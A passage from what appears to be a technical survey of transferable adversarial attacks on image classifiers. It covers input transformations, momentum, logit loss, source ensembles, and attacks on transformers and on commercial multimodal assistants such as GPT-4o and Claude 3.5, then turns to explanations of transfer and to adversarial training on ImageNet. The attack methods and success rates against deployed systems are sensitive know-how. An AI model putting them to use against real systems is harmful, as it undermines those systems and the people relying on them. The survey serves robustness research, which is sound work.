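Half of the time, T enlarges the image from 299 pixels across to a random size below 330, then places it at a random position in a 330-pixel frame padded with zeros. Otherwise, T leaves the image unchanged. The attack backpropagates the gradient through the resizing to the original pixels, so the perturbation still applies to the original image. Averaging over sizes and positions weakens any pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the source model's filters.

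The table gives average success rates over the twelve pairs of different networks among Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. Both studies used only images that every tested network classified correctly.

| Attack | Dong and colleagues (ε = 16, 1,000 images) | Xie and colleagues (ε = 15, 5,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% | 23.9% |
| Plain iterative | 24.2% | 15.6% |
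| Random resizing | – | 36.9% |
| Momentum | 52.4% | 41.4% |
| Momentum and random resizing | – | 65.3% |

The two methods work well together. Xie and colleagues also varied how often T alters the image when the attack uses several source networks. Altering the image more often raised the attack's success rate on the held-out network and lowered it on the source networks, as one would expect if the alterations reduce overfitting.

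Many later attacks use other transformations, and most compute gradients on several altered copies per step and average them. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as an implicit ensemble. With a source network f and N transformations, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

(1/N) · [J(f(T₁(X + δ)), y) + … + J(f(T_N(X + δ)), y)].

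Each transformation followed by the classifier f behaves like a slightly different network, although all N networks share the same weights. One attack may therefore beat another only because it averages over more of them, and *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation* argues for comparing attacks at equal N.

Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of transformations and optimisers at ε = 8/255, using one altered copy per step. The best combination added random noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a variant of momentum. It cut the targets' accuracy to 42.4%, averaged over ten source networks, compared with 87.8% for the plain attack from ResNet-50 alone.

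Adding more kinds of transformation usually helped, but rescaling pixel values or mixing in other images made the best set slightly worse. The choice of momentum variant hardly mattered, since the three best combinations used three different variants and were within 0.04 points of one another. Work on such variants continues, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports higher average success after adding adaptive steps to eight existing momentum attacks.

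### Targeted attacks: longer runs and a different loss

Early targeted attacks almost never made a second network predict the chosen label. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) attributed this partly to stopping the attacks too soon. Researchers usually ran 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks but far too few for targeted ones to converge.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum alone made little difference to the plain attack's poor results. They argue that momentum steadies the direction of the attack but does not point it more accurately at the chosen class.

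They also changed the loss. A network first gives each class j a score zⱼ, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For a chosen class t,

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The usual loss for a targeted attack is cross-entropy, −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₜ is the source classifier's logit for the target class and pₜ is the probability it assigns to that class. The derivative with respect to zₜ is −1 + pₜ, which approaches zero as the attack succeeds on the source and pₜ approaches 1. At pₜ = 0.99 it is only −0.01. Zhao and colleagues instead used the loss −zₜ, whose derivative is always −1, so the attack can keep raising the logit long after the source starts assigning the image to the target class.

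This derivation is not a complete explanation, because a sign step moves every pixel value by α however small the gradient is, and momentum also divides out the gradient's size. The gradients of the two losses must also differ in direction. Minimizing cross-entropy lowers the scores of rival classes while raising the chosen one, whereas −zₜ depends only on the chosen class's score.

The logit loss does clearly better than cross-entropy in measurements. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), targeted attacks from ResNet-50 on four transformers succeeded 3.1% of the time on average with cross-entropy and 9.5% with the logit loss. Other attacks in the same comparison reached 12% to 13%, and fine-tuning the perturbations in a second stage raised the best average to 16.2%.

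*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports targeted success rates for the logit loss after 20, 100 and 300 steps, combined with momentum, random resizing and a method that smooths the gradient. The averages over the twelve pairs of four convolutional networks were 8.4%, 19.5% and 22.4%. A single rate means little without the names of the two networks, because the easiest pair went from 31.4% to 71.8%, while the hardest reached only 1.3% after 300 steps.

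Other researchers had meanwhile trained a separate network to produce the perturbations. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues (2021) used this approach to reach a targeted success rate of 32.6% from a VGG-19 to a WideResNet, which they reported was 16 times the rate of attacks computed separately for each image. Zhao and colleagues reported that the logit loss gave better results than this approach, with no extra training or data. Targeted attacks also transfer better when the source network has had light adversarial training.

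### More source networks

If source networks are the training data, an attacker should want more of them. Liu and colleagues' ensemble attack of 2016 averaged the networks' probabilities. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead,

z(X) = w₁z₁(X) + … + w_K z_K(X),

where the weights w add up to 1, and then computed the ordinary loss from the result. In their tests with three source networks, this time using momentum, averaging logits fooled the held-out fourth network on 78.8% of images, compared with 75.4% for averaging probabilities and 72.6% for averaging losses. The plain iterative attack with averaged logits managed 57.8%, and momentum from a single source 52.4%.

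Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 source networks. They took 100 images, set ε = 8/255 and aimed at five chosen labels, such as "cat" and "ship". The seven targets were Swin transformers and two kinds of convolutional network, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt, none of them among the sources. The success rate roughly followed

success rate = a · log T + C,

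where T is the number of source networks and a and C are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of T thus adds about the same number of percentage points, and going from 32 networks to 64 gains no more than going from one to two.

The formula must fail eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, the researchers had to reduce ε to 2/255 to see the trend, because larger perturbations soon fooled the targets every time. With few source networks, the success rate also varied widely depending on which ones the researchers chose. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* includes a proof that the perturbation approaches the best possible one at a rate of 1/√T, but the proof assumes that the source networks are drawn independently from the population of all classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that networks trained on the same ImageNet images don't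 meet this assumption.

Simple averaging fails with many source networks because their gradients point in conflicting directions. As the number of networks, T, grows, the gradients increasingly cancel and the momentum attack stops making progress. The scaling experiments therefore used a more elaborate optimiser, which looks for perturbations close to an optimum for every source network at once.

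An attacker who can query the target needs fewer networks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) adjusts the weight given to each source network based on the target's outputs. With 20 source networks and perturbations of up to 16, nearly every targeted attack succeeded within 50 queries.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Adversarial examples now almost always transfer between convolutional networks under the usual test conditions, so recent work concentrates on transformers. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, distort copies of the image as though the camera had moved. At every step, their attack makes 20 copies by randomly shifting the image's four corners and stretching the image to fit, then averages the copies' gradients.

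The table gives average success rates for untargeted attacks generated on ResNet-50, with ten steps and ε = 16/255. The convolutional targets are DenseNet-121, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3, and the transformer targets are ViT, LeViT, ConViT and PiT. All five attacks use momentum.

| Attack | Copies per step | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 1 | 73.4% | 19.0% |
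| Random resizing | 1 | 89.5% | 27.9% |
| Perspective changes | 20 | 99.3% | 66.4% |
| Perspective changes and multi-scale resizing | 20 | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Search over many transformations | 200 | 99.7% | 88.5% |

Part of the improvement comes from computing more gradients. The attack in the last row takes 6.4 seconds per image on one graphics card, while perspective changes alone take 0.7. The type of transformation also matters. On ConViT, the momentum attack succeeded on 13.7% of images. Elastic warping raised that to 23.0%, and perspective changes raised it to 49.3%. Elastic warping is more flexible, but it bends straight lines and distorts objects. Liang and colleagues suggest that this makes the gradients less reliable.

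Using several convolutional sources narrows the gap further. With four sources, attacks using perspective changes and multi-scale resizing fooled the same transformers 88.1% of the time. An attacker can also use a transformer as the source. Li and colleagues found that transformers were generally better sources than older convolutional networks for attacks that modify how the gradient is computed.

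### Test conditions behind the published rates

Most of these success rates were measured under conditions that favor the attacker. Many papers use ε = 16/255, four times the limit on the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet. Dong and colleagues found that the success rate on a second network grew roughly in proportion to ε, so rates at 4/255 would be much lower.

Many also use the same 1,000 images, which the organisers of a 2017 contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS) released. A shared set makes papers easier to compare, but attack designers have tuned their methods on it for years. The choice of images can affect results a great deal. In the table of momentum results above, the plain iterative attack averaged 24.2% in the first study and 15.6% in the second, on the same four types of network and at nearly the same ε. The number of steps also differed, but the second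 study's steps added up to a greater total distance, which should have helped the attack.

The way authors count successes can raise the figures further. Liang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, even on images the target might have misclassified anyway. Their averages also include the source network, which the attack nearly always fools. Leaving it out lowers the average from 49.5% to 42.3% for momentum and from 85.5% to 83.5% for perspective changes with multi-scale resizing. With four source networks, half of the eight networks in the average are sources, and leaving them out lowers it from 94.1% to 88.1%.

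Testing on old defended networks can exaggerate progress. Papers still commonly use three networks trained in 2017 on attacks transferred from other networks. An earlier attack that shuffles image blocks had a 46.0% success rate on one of these networks, while Liang and colleagues' strongest single-source attack in the same test reached 65.3%. On a network with standard adversarial training, the success rate rose only from 41.0% to 43.5%.

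A company testing its own classifier also has to decide which source networks to use. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that no one can cover all possible sources and recommend including at least one network whose internal responses closely resemble the target's and at least one whose responses differ. They do not test whether this selection predicts real attacks better than a random one.

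### Multimodal systems

Perturbations made on open networks have also fooled commercial multimodal systems, which answer questions about images in words. The two studies below tested systems from 2023 and 2024. Their makers have since released newer ones, which may respond differently.

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* used 12 open versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attack altered a photograph until its embedding resembled that of a picture of another object, such as a cat. The researchers then asked each system to describe the altered photograph and counted a success if the description mentioned that object. The table averages their results over five objects.

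| System | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |

Doubling ε roughly doubled the success rate. The object mattered almost as much. At ε = 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the cat in 99% of cases but the car in only 52%. The researchers also used a stricter score, rejecting images that a language model rated as badly corrupted. By that score, success at ε = 8/255 was above 30% for most objects.

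Liang and colleagues set an easier goal, to stop the system from recognising the true object, and used only ResNet-50 as the source. They asked each system whether the image was a photo of the true class, and counted "no" as a success. On 100 images at ε = 16/255, their strongest attack succeeded on 57% against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude 3.5 and 91% against Qwen2-VL. The first two figures have a margin of error of about ten points, so the attack may have worked equally well on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

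## Why one perturbation fools different networks

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for transfer. Networks may be nearly linear and learn similar weights. They may share many adversarial directions. Transfer may depend on how well two networks' gradients align and how smooth the source network is. Finally, networks may rely on the same fragile patterns in the data. The explanations overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others don't.

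### Similar weights and nearly perpendicular gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their linear account of adversarial examples to explain transfer. As Wiyatno and colleagues summarise it, the direction of a perturbation is what matters, and different networks learn similar functions, so a direction that fools one should fool the others. If two networks act like linear classifiers with similar weights, their gradients on the same image should point in similar directions.

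Liu and colleagues checked this on their five ImageNet networks by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, with the highest for two ResNets. Goodfellow and colleagues had tested their account on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it does not hold for ImageNet networks.

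They then mapped the networks' decision boundaries, the borders between regions of images that get different labels. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded every network's label at each point. The region labeled "anemone fish" had nearly the same outline for all five networks and was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

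The gradients can differ even though the boundaries are similar, because a gradient is the slope of the loss at the original image and the boundary lies some distance away. A large perturbation can also transfer when the gradients share only a small component. These networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three color channels, or 150,528 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.0026, so an average cosine of 0.02 between gradients is a weak but real similarity. In a linear approximation, a step along VGG-16's gradient raises another network's loss about one-fiftieth as much as an equally long step along that network's own gradient, but about eight times as much as a typical random step.

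This fits the transfer results, in which Liu and colleagues' smallest perturbations rarely fooled a second network and their large ones usually did.

The map covers one image and one plane, so it can't show how often boundaries align this well, but it does reveal a problem for the linear account. In a linear model, moving backwards along the gradient would make "anemone fish" ever more probable, but here it took the image out of the correct region much sooner than moving in the random direction did. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

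Unlike the other networks' maps, VGG-16's also had a small hole inside the correct region. An image in such a hole fools only VGG-16, and Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why some very small perturbations don't transfer.

### Many adversarial directions

A gradient attack follows one direction, but many others also raise the loss. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted them by searching for perturbations that are all perpendicular to one another and all fool the network. Suppose each perturbation needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient to raise the loss enough. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so the largest possible number of directions is

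k = min{⌊1/α²⌋, d},

where d is the number of input values and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A threshold of α = 0.15, for example, allows 44 directions.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on two fully connected MNIST networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 5. On average, they found 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. This matches the account's distinctive prediction that adversarial images fill a continuous region, so an attacker who finds a few transferable perturbations can combine them into many more.

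Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. The search found 15.18 on the source, but only 2.24 transferred to the target. Random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. The perturbations were also large. A norm of 5 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit changes each pixel by about 46 of the 255 levels.

These counts come from small images and don't apply to ImageNet, but the formula helps interpret Liu and colleagues' cosines. Up to 2,500 mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.02 with the same gradient. Many networks could therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients and still be vulnerable to the same perturbation, if it is large enough.

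Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different MNIST models. Along the adversarial direction, a typical digit was 1.64 from the source network's boundary, and a second network's boundary was on average 0.32 nearer or farther. A perturbation of about 2 would therefore usually cross both. This explains why transfer keeps rising with ε after the attack fools the source every time, because a larger perturbation moves the image past other networks' boundaries too.

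Cox and Bunzel use this account to advise on choosing source networks. They expect similar networks to share more adversarial directions, but they also want the test to include dissimilar networks, to cover directions that the similar ones miss.

### Alignment, smoothness and sensitivity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived three quantities that affect transfer. They defined an attack's transferability as the target's loss on the adversarial example and approximated that loss as linear. If the attacker takes a step of L2 length ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss then rises by about

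ε · S · R.

S is the length of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖₂, and measures how sensitive the target is to any small change. R is the cosine between the gradients of the source and the target,

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖₂ ‖∇ℓ‖₂),

where ℓ̂ is the source's loss and ℓ the target's. With full access to the target, R would be 1, so R is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives transfer.

The third quantity, V, concerns the source alone. It is the variance of the source's loss at a given image when the attacker retrains the source on different samples of the same kind of data:

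V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])².

If V is high, an iterative attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only in the trained copy it attacks. This is a more exact version of the explanation that iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, attacks transferred much better from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 than in the other direction. R can't explain this difference because it is a cosine, which is the same in both directions. The difference must come from the target's sensitivity, the source's variability or the curvature that the linear approximation leaves out.

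To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the source and the target. They trained a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. The simple versions had stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions and keeps the learned function smooth.

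The simpler classifiers had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. Attacks built on them also transferred better, even when these classifiers were trained on a fifth of the data. Pairs with higher gradient alignment (R) kept more of the white-box attack's effect. The main results were the same for Android malware, but the study did not include ImageNet networks. Gradient size (S) and loss variability (V) are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so they can't rank a ResNet against a transformer.

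The framework predicts which attacks will transfer once the gradients are known, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients.

### Fragile features in the data

Perturbations probably transfer between networks partly because the networks learn from the same kind of data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an attack that uses no source network. They shifted MNIST images of 3s and 7s towards the opposite class along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The digits stayed legible, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

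They also made transfer fail by adding a signal to two central pixels. The signal had the same sign at both pixels in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier cannot use that signal, but a quadratic one can because it can multiply pixel values together. On the original digits, perturbations had transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. With the signal added, they no longer transferred, though both models remained easy to fool. Two vulnerable models therefore need not share weaknesses if they rely on different information.

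Ilyas and colleagues developed this idea into a general explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

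Some features that help classify ordinary images are non-robust, meaning an attacker can reverse them with a change too small for people to notice. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool all of the networks.

### Training on images with the "wrong" labels

Surprisingly, this explanation implies that adversarial perturbations should contain enough real information about a class to train a new network to recognize it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction.

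1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. For every training image, they chose a new class t and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network classify the image as t.
3. They labelled the altered image t. A picture of a dog, still plainly a dog, might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

On CIFAR-10 the perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is a root-mean-square change of at most about 2.3 out of 255 levels. The target class t was either chosen at random or set to the class after the original one in the list. The experiments also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean test images.

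| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels shifted to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because "dog" covers 118 of the 203 original classes.

The test with shifted labels is stricter because the visible content of every picture perfectly predicts its assigned label, which is the wrong class. A network that had learned only from what people can see would label every dog as the next class and score close to zero on the true labels. The new network instead got 43.7% of the true labels right and gave the shifted label on only 16.2% of images.

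In a control experiment, the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network. The new network's accuracy then fell to 5.8%, and the network gave the shifted label on 65.5% of images, so it had learned from the visible content. The useful information in the main experiment must have come from the ordinary network's perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer by training five architectures on the shifted-label images made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that scored higher on clean images after this training. None of the other three explanations predicts this relationship. The experiment covered only five architectures, but a second version with targeted attacks gave the same pattern.

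The account also predicts that networks will often make the same mistake, because a perturbation that adds features of one class should push every network towards that class. Results from Liu and colleagues partly support this. They made images with the fast gradient method on VGG-16 and looked at those that two networks both misclassified. The two networks gave the same wrong label in 13% to 35% of cases, depending on the pair, far more than expected by chance with 1,000 classes. But some of this agreement must come from similar classes, such as dog breeds, which networks can confuse after almost any disturbance.

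### Replies to the experiment

In a published reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh showed that the random-label images leak some visible information, because pushing an image towards class t can also add a trace of t's robust features. He found that a network could get a small amount of test accuracy from this leakage. The control experiment also suggests leakage, since perturbations from the adversarially trained network gave 25.2% accuracy with random labels, compared with 10% for guessing. Leakage doesn't explain the shifted-label result, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

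Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer, and found that a network couldn't learn to classify from them. This supports the link between transferable perturbations and useful features. It also shows that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features, which Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. On this view, the examples that transfer exploit useful features, while many of the rest are bugs.

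In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 21.9% accuracy under attack at an L2 norm of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. On a harder test, with ε = 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports only 2.0% for training on such images and 61.6% for adversarial training. Removing fragile features from the data therefore protects much less than the first result suggested, but this does not affect the relabelling experiment.

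### Adversarially trained networks as sources

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained networks are good sources of transferable perturbations. These networks have largely stopped using fragile features, which suggests that such features are not the only cause of transfer. They adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer architectures on ImageNet and tested transfer on a subset of them. The sources were four small networks (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions.

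Awad and colleagues attacked 2,000 validation images at ε = 16 with a momentum attack that averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer. The first row is the average of the clean accuracies they list for each target.

| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
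|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained source did better than the standard source in all 32 pairings with adversarially trained targets, by 35 points on average. Against standard targets its advantage was only about six points, and the standard source did better in five of the 32 pairings. Most of these five involved closely related networks. For example, attacks from the standard DenseNet-121 reduced the standard DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with a standard source.

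Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to which parts of an image the networks use. In maps of the pixels that most influenced each answer, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and background. Perturbations to the parts that every network uses should transfer more widely. A few such maps can illustrate this explanation but are weak evidence for it.

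Demontis and colleagues' account predicts the same thing for a different reason. Adversarial training tends to make a network smoother, which should make it a better source and a harder target. The results fit both parts, since the adversarially trained targets lost only 16 points to attacks from standard sources. But Awad and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment or variability, so their results can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of shared visible features.

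Perturbation size helps to reconcile these results with the relabelling experiment. Awad and colleagues trained their networks at ε = 2 but attacked at ε = 16, which is enough to disturb even features that survive small perturbations. In Ilyas and colleagues' control, the attack was no larger than the perturbations used to train the robust network, and a new network learned almost nothing useful from the perturbed images. If the feature account is right, adversarially trained sources should therefore lose their advantage as ε shrinks towards the training value. Awad and colleagues compared transfer only at ε = 16, so this remains untested.

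The finding also seems to conflict with Kurakin and colleagues' earlier result that one-step attacks transfer poorly from networks trained on such attacks. The difference probably depends on whether the source network's gradient is still informative. Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one and found that training had moved the decision boundary very little. The average gap between the two networks' boundaries in the adversarial direction was 0.63, compared with 0.32 for two undefended networks. They argue that such training can leave the weaknesses roughly where they were and damage the gradient that an attacker would use to find them. An attack computed from a misleading gradient is weak against other networks as well as the source.

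Awad and colleagues trained differently, processing each batch of images four times and carrying the perturbation over from one pass to the next, which works more like a multi-step attack. Their DenseNet-121 had 63.5% accuracy on clean images and 33.3% under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 2, which suggests real but limited robustness. They also attacked with many steps instead of one. One could test this explanation directly by training the same architecture both ways and comparing the two versions as sources under one-step and iterative attacks.

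## Adversarial training on ImageNet with one-step attacks

Adversarial training defends a network by repeatedly generating adversarial images against its current version during training and training it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST in 2014, giving clean and adversarial images equal weight in the loss. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the protection came from the computed direction of the change.

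Kurakin and colleagues adapted adversarial training to Inception v3 and ImageNet. They used step l.l. instead of FGSM because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to predict the true label from the perturbation.

### The procedure

Each of 50 machines repeats the same steps:

1. Read 32 training images and their labels.
2. Draw a separate ε for each of the first 16 images.
3. Attack those 16 images with step l.l., using the network's current weights.
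4. Replace the 16 originals with the altered versions, which leaves 16 clean and 16 adversarial images.
5. Compute the loss on all 32 images, using the true labels, and its gradient with respect to the network's weights.
6. Combine the gradients from all the machines and update the weights.

Kurakin and colleagues ran about 150,000 updates of 1,600 images each, for a total of about 240 million images, or about 187 passes through the training set. Accuracy peaked between 130,000 and 150,000 updates and could drop by a fraction of a percent after that.

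They trained without adversarial images for the first 10,000 updates, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Waiting as long as 40,000 updates hardly changed the final accuracy on clean images, but longer delays could lower accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%.

One-step attacks keep the computation for adversarial training manageable. Step l.l. needs one forward and one backward pass per image, about as much computation as training on that image. Attacking 16 images, half of each batch, therefore adds roughly half to the computation of ordinary training. A twenty-step attack on the same images would bring the total to about eleven times that of ordinary training.

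### How much each image counts

The loss for a batch of m images, k of them adversarial, is

Loss = [Σ_clean J(Xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · Σ_adv J(X′ᵢ, yᵢ)] / [(m − k) + λk].

J is again the classification loss, and λ is the weight of an adversarial image relative to a clean one. Kurakin and colleagues used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so the denominator is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8. Each clean image has a weight of 1/20.8, or about 0.048, and each adversarial image a weight of 0.3/20.8, or about 0.014. In ordinary training, every image has a weight of 1/32, or about 0.031.

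Adversarial images make up half of each batch but receive only 23% of the total weight in the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave them 50%.

### Random perturbation sizes

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with a single fixed ε, the network became robust only to that ε. They didn't explain why, but a one-step attack changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so a network trained at ε = 16 is never trained on fainter perturbations.

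They solved this by drawing ε at random for each image, as the absolute value of a sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at 16. This makes small perturbations the most common. The median ε is about 5, and only about 9% of adversarial training images have an ε above 12.

### Mixed batches

Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals with the mean and variance of the current batch during training and with stored averages at test time. Kurakin and colleagues found that training worked well only when each batch contained both clean and adversarial images. A likely reason is that the stored averages then match the batches the network trained on.

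Later experiments cast doubt on this advice for stronger attacks. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a 30-step attack at ε = 16, then tested it with a 2,000-step targeted attack. Training on batches that mixed clean and adversarial images gave 20.9% accuracy, while training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2%. Mixing the images but normalising each kind separately gave 38.3%, so the shared normalisation accounted for nearly all the difference.

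*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares the batch normalization means and variances stored in two ResNet-26 networks, one trained on clean ImageNet images and one on adversarial images. These values differ clearly between the networks, which makes it hard to use one set for both kinds of image.

### Results against one-step attacks

The table gives top-1 accuracy on all 50,000 validation images. Kurakin and colleagues attacked each network with step l.l., using that network's own gradients. The deeper network is Inception v3 with two extra blocks of layers.

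| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Normal | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper | Normal | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised Inception v3's top-1 accuracy on one-step adversarial images from 29.5% to 73.9%, within four points of its accuracy on clean images. Top-5 accuracy on the adversarial images rose from 57.2% to 91.4%. On clean images, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.8 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.2 points.

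Adversarial training also protected the network against one-step attacks that it had not trained on. In a comparison using shorter training runs of 90,000 updates, Kurakin and colleagues tested with FGSM at ε = 16. Accuracy was 36.7% after normal training, 72.2% after training with step l.l. and 72.5% after training with steps towards a random class. Training with an attack designed to make the network as uncertain as possible raised accuracy only to 54.8%. Training with random noise gave 32% to 33%, which is lower than normal training.

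*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) offers a reason why training on one one-step attack protects against others. After such training, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images are much less similar, even for small perturbations. FGSM and step l.l. both take a single step based on the gradient at the clean image, which then poorly predicts what raises the loss further away.

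In the main results, the adversarially trained Inception v3 scored higher at ε = 8 (74.5%) than at ε = 2 (73.5%), a difference larger than the sampling error. Accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise with ε, because an attacker who may change pixels by up to 8 levels can also change them by only 2. Step l.l. must therefore be weaker than the best possible attack at ε = 8.

### How many adversarial images per batch

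Kurakin and colleagues also varied k, the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32. The second column of the table is the share of the total weight those images carry, assuming λ stayed at 0.3. The attack is again step l.l.

| Adversarial images (k) | Share of weight | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
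| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Including four adversarial images per batch gave most of the gain in accuracy on adversarial images, without measurably reducing accuracy on clean ones. Using more than 16 barely improved adversarial accuracy further and lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.3 points, so the final setup used 16. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had trained on entirely adversarial batches without losing clean accuracy.

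That choice rests on a weak test. Xie and Yuille found that removing the clean images nearly doubled accuracy under a strong iterative attack, which a comparison based on step l.l. could not have revealed. But they also trained on a much stronger attack, so their result doesn't show that removing clean images would have helped one-step training in the same way.

### Depth and width

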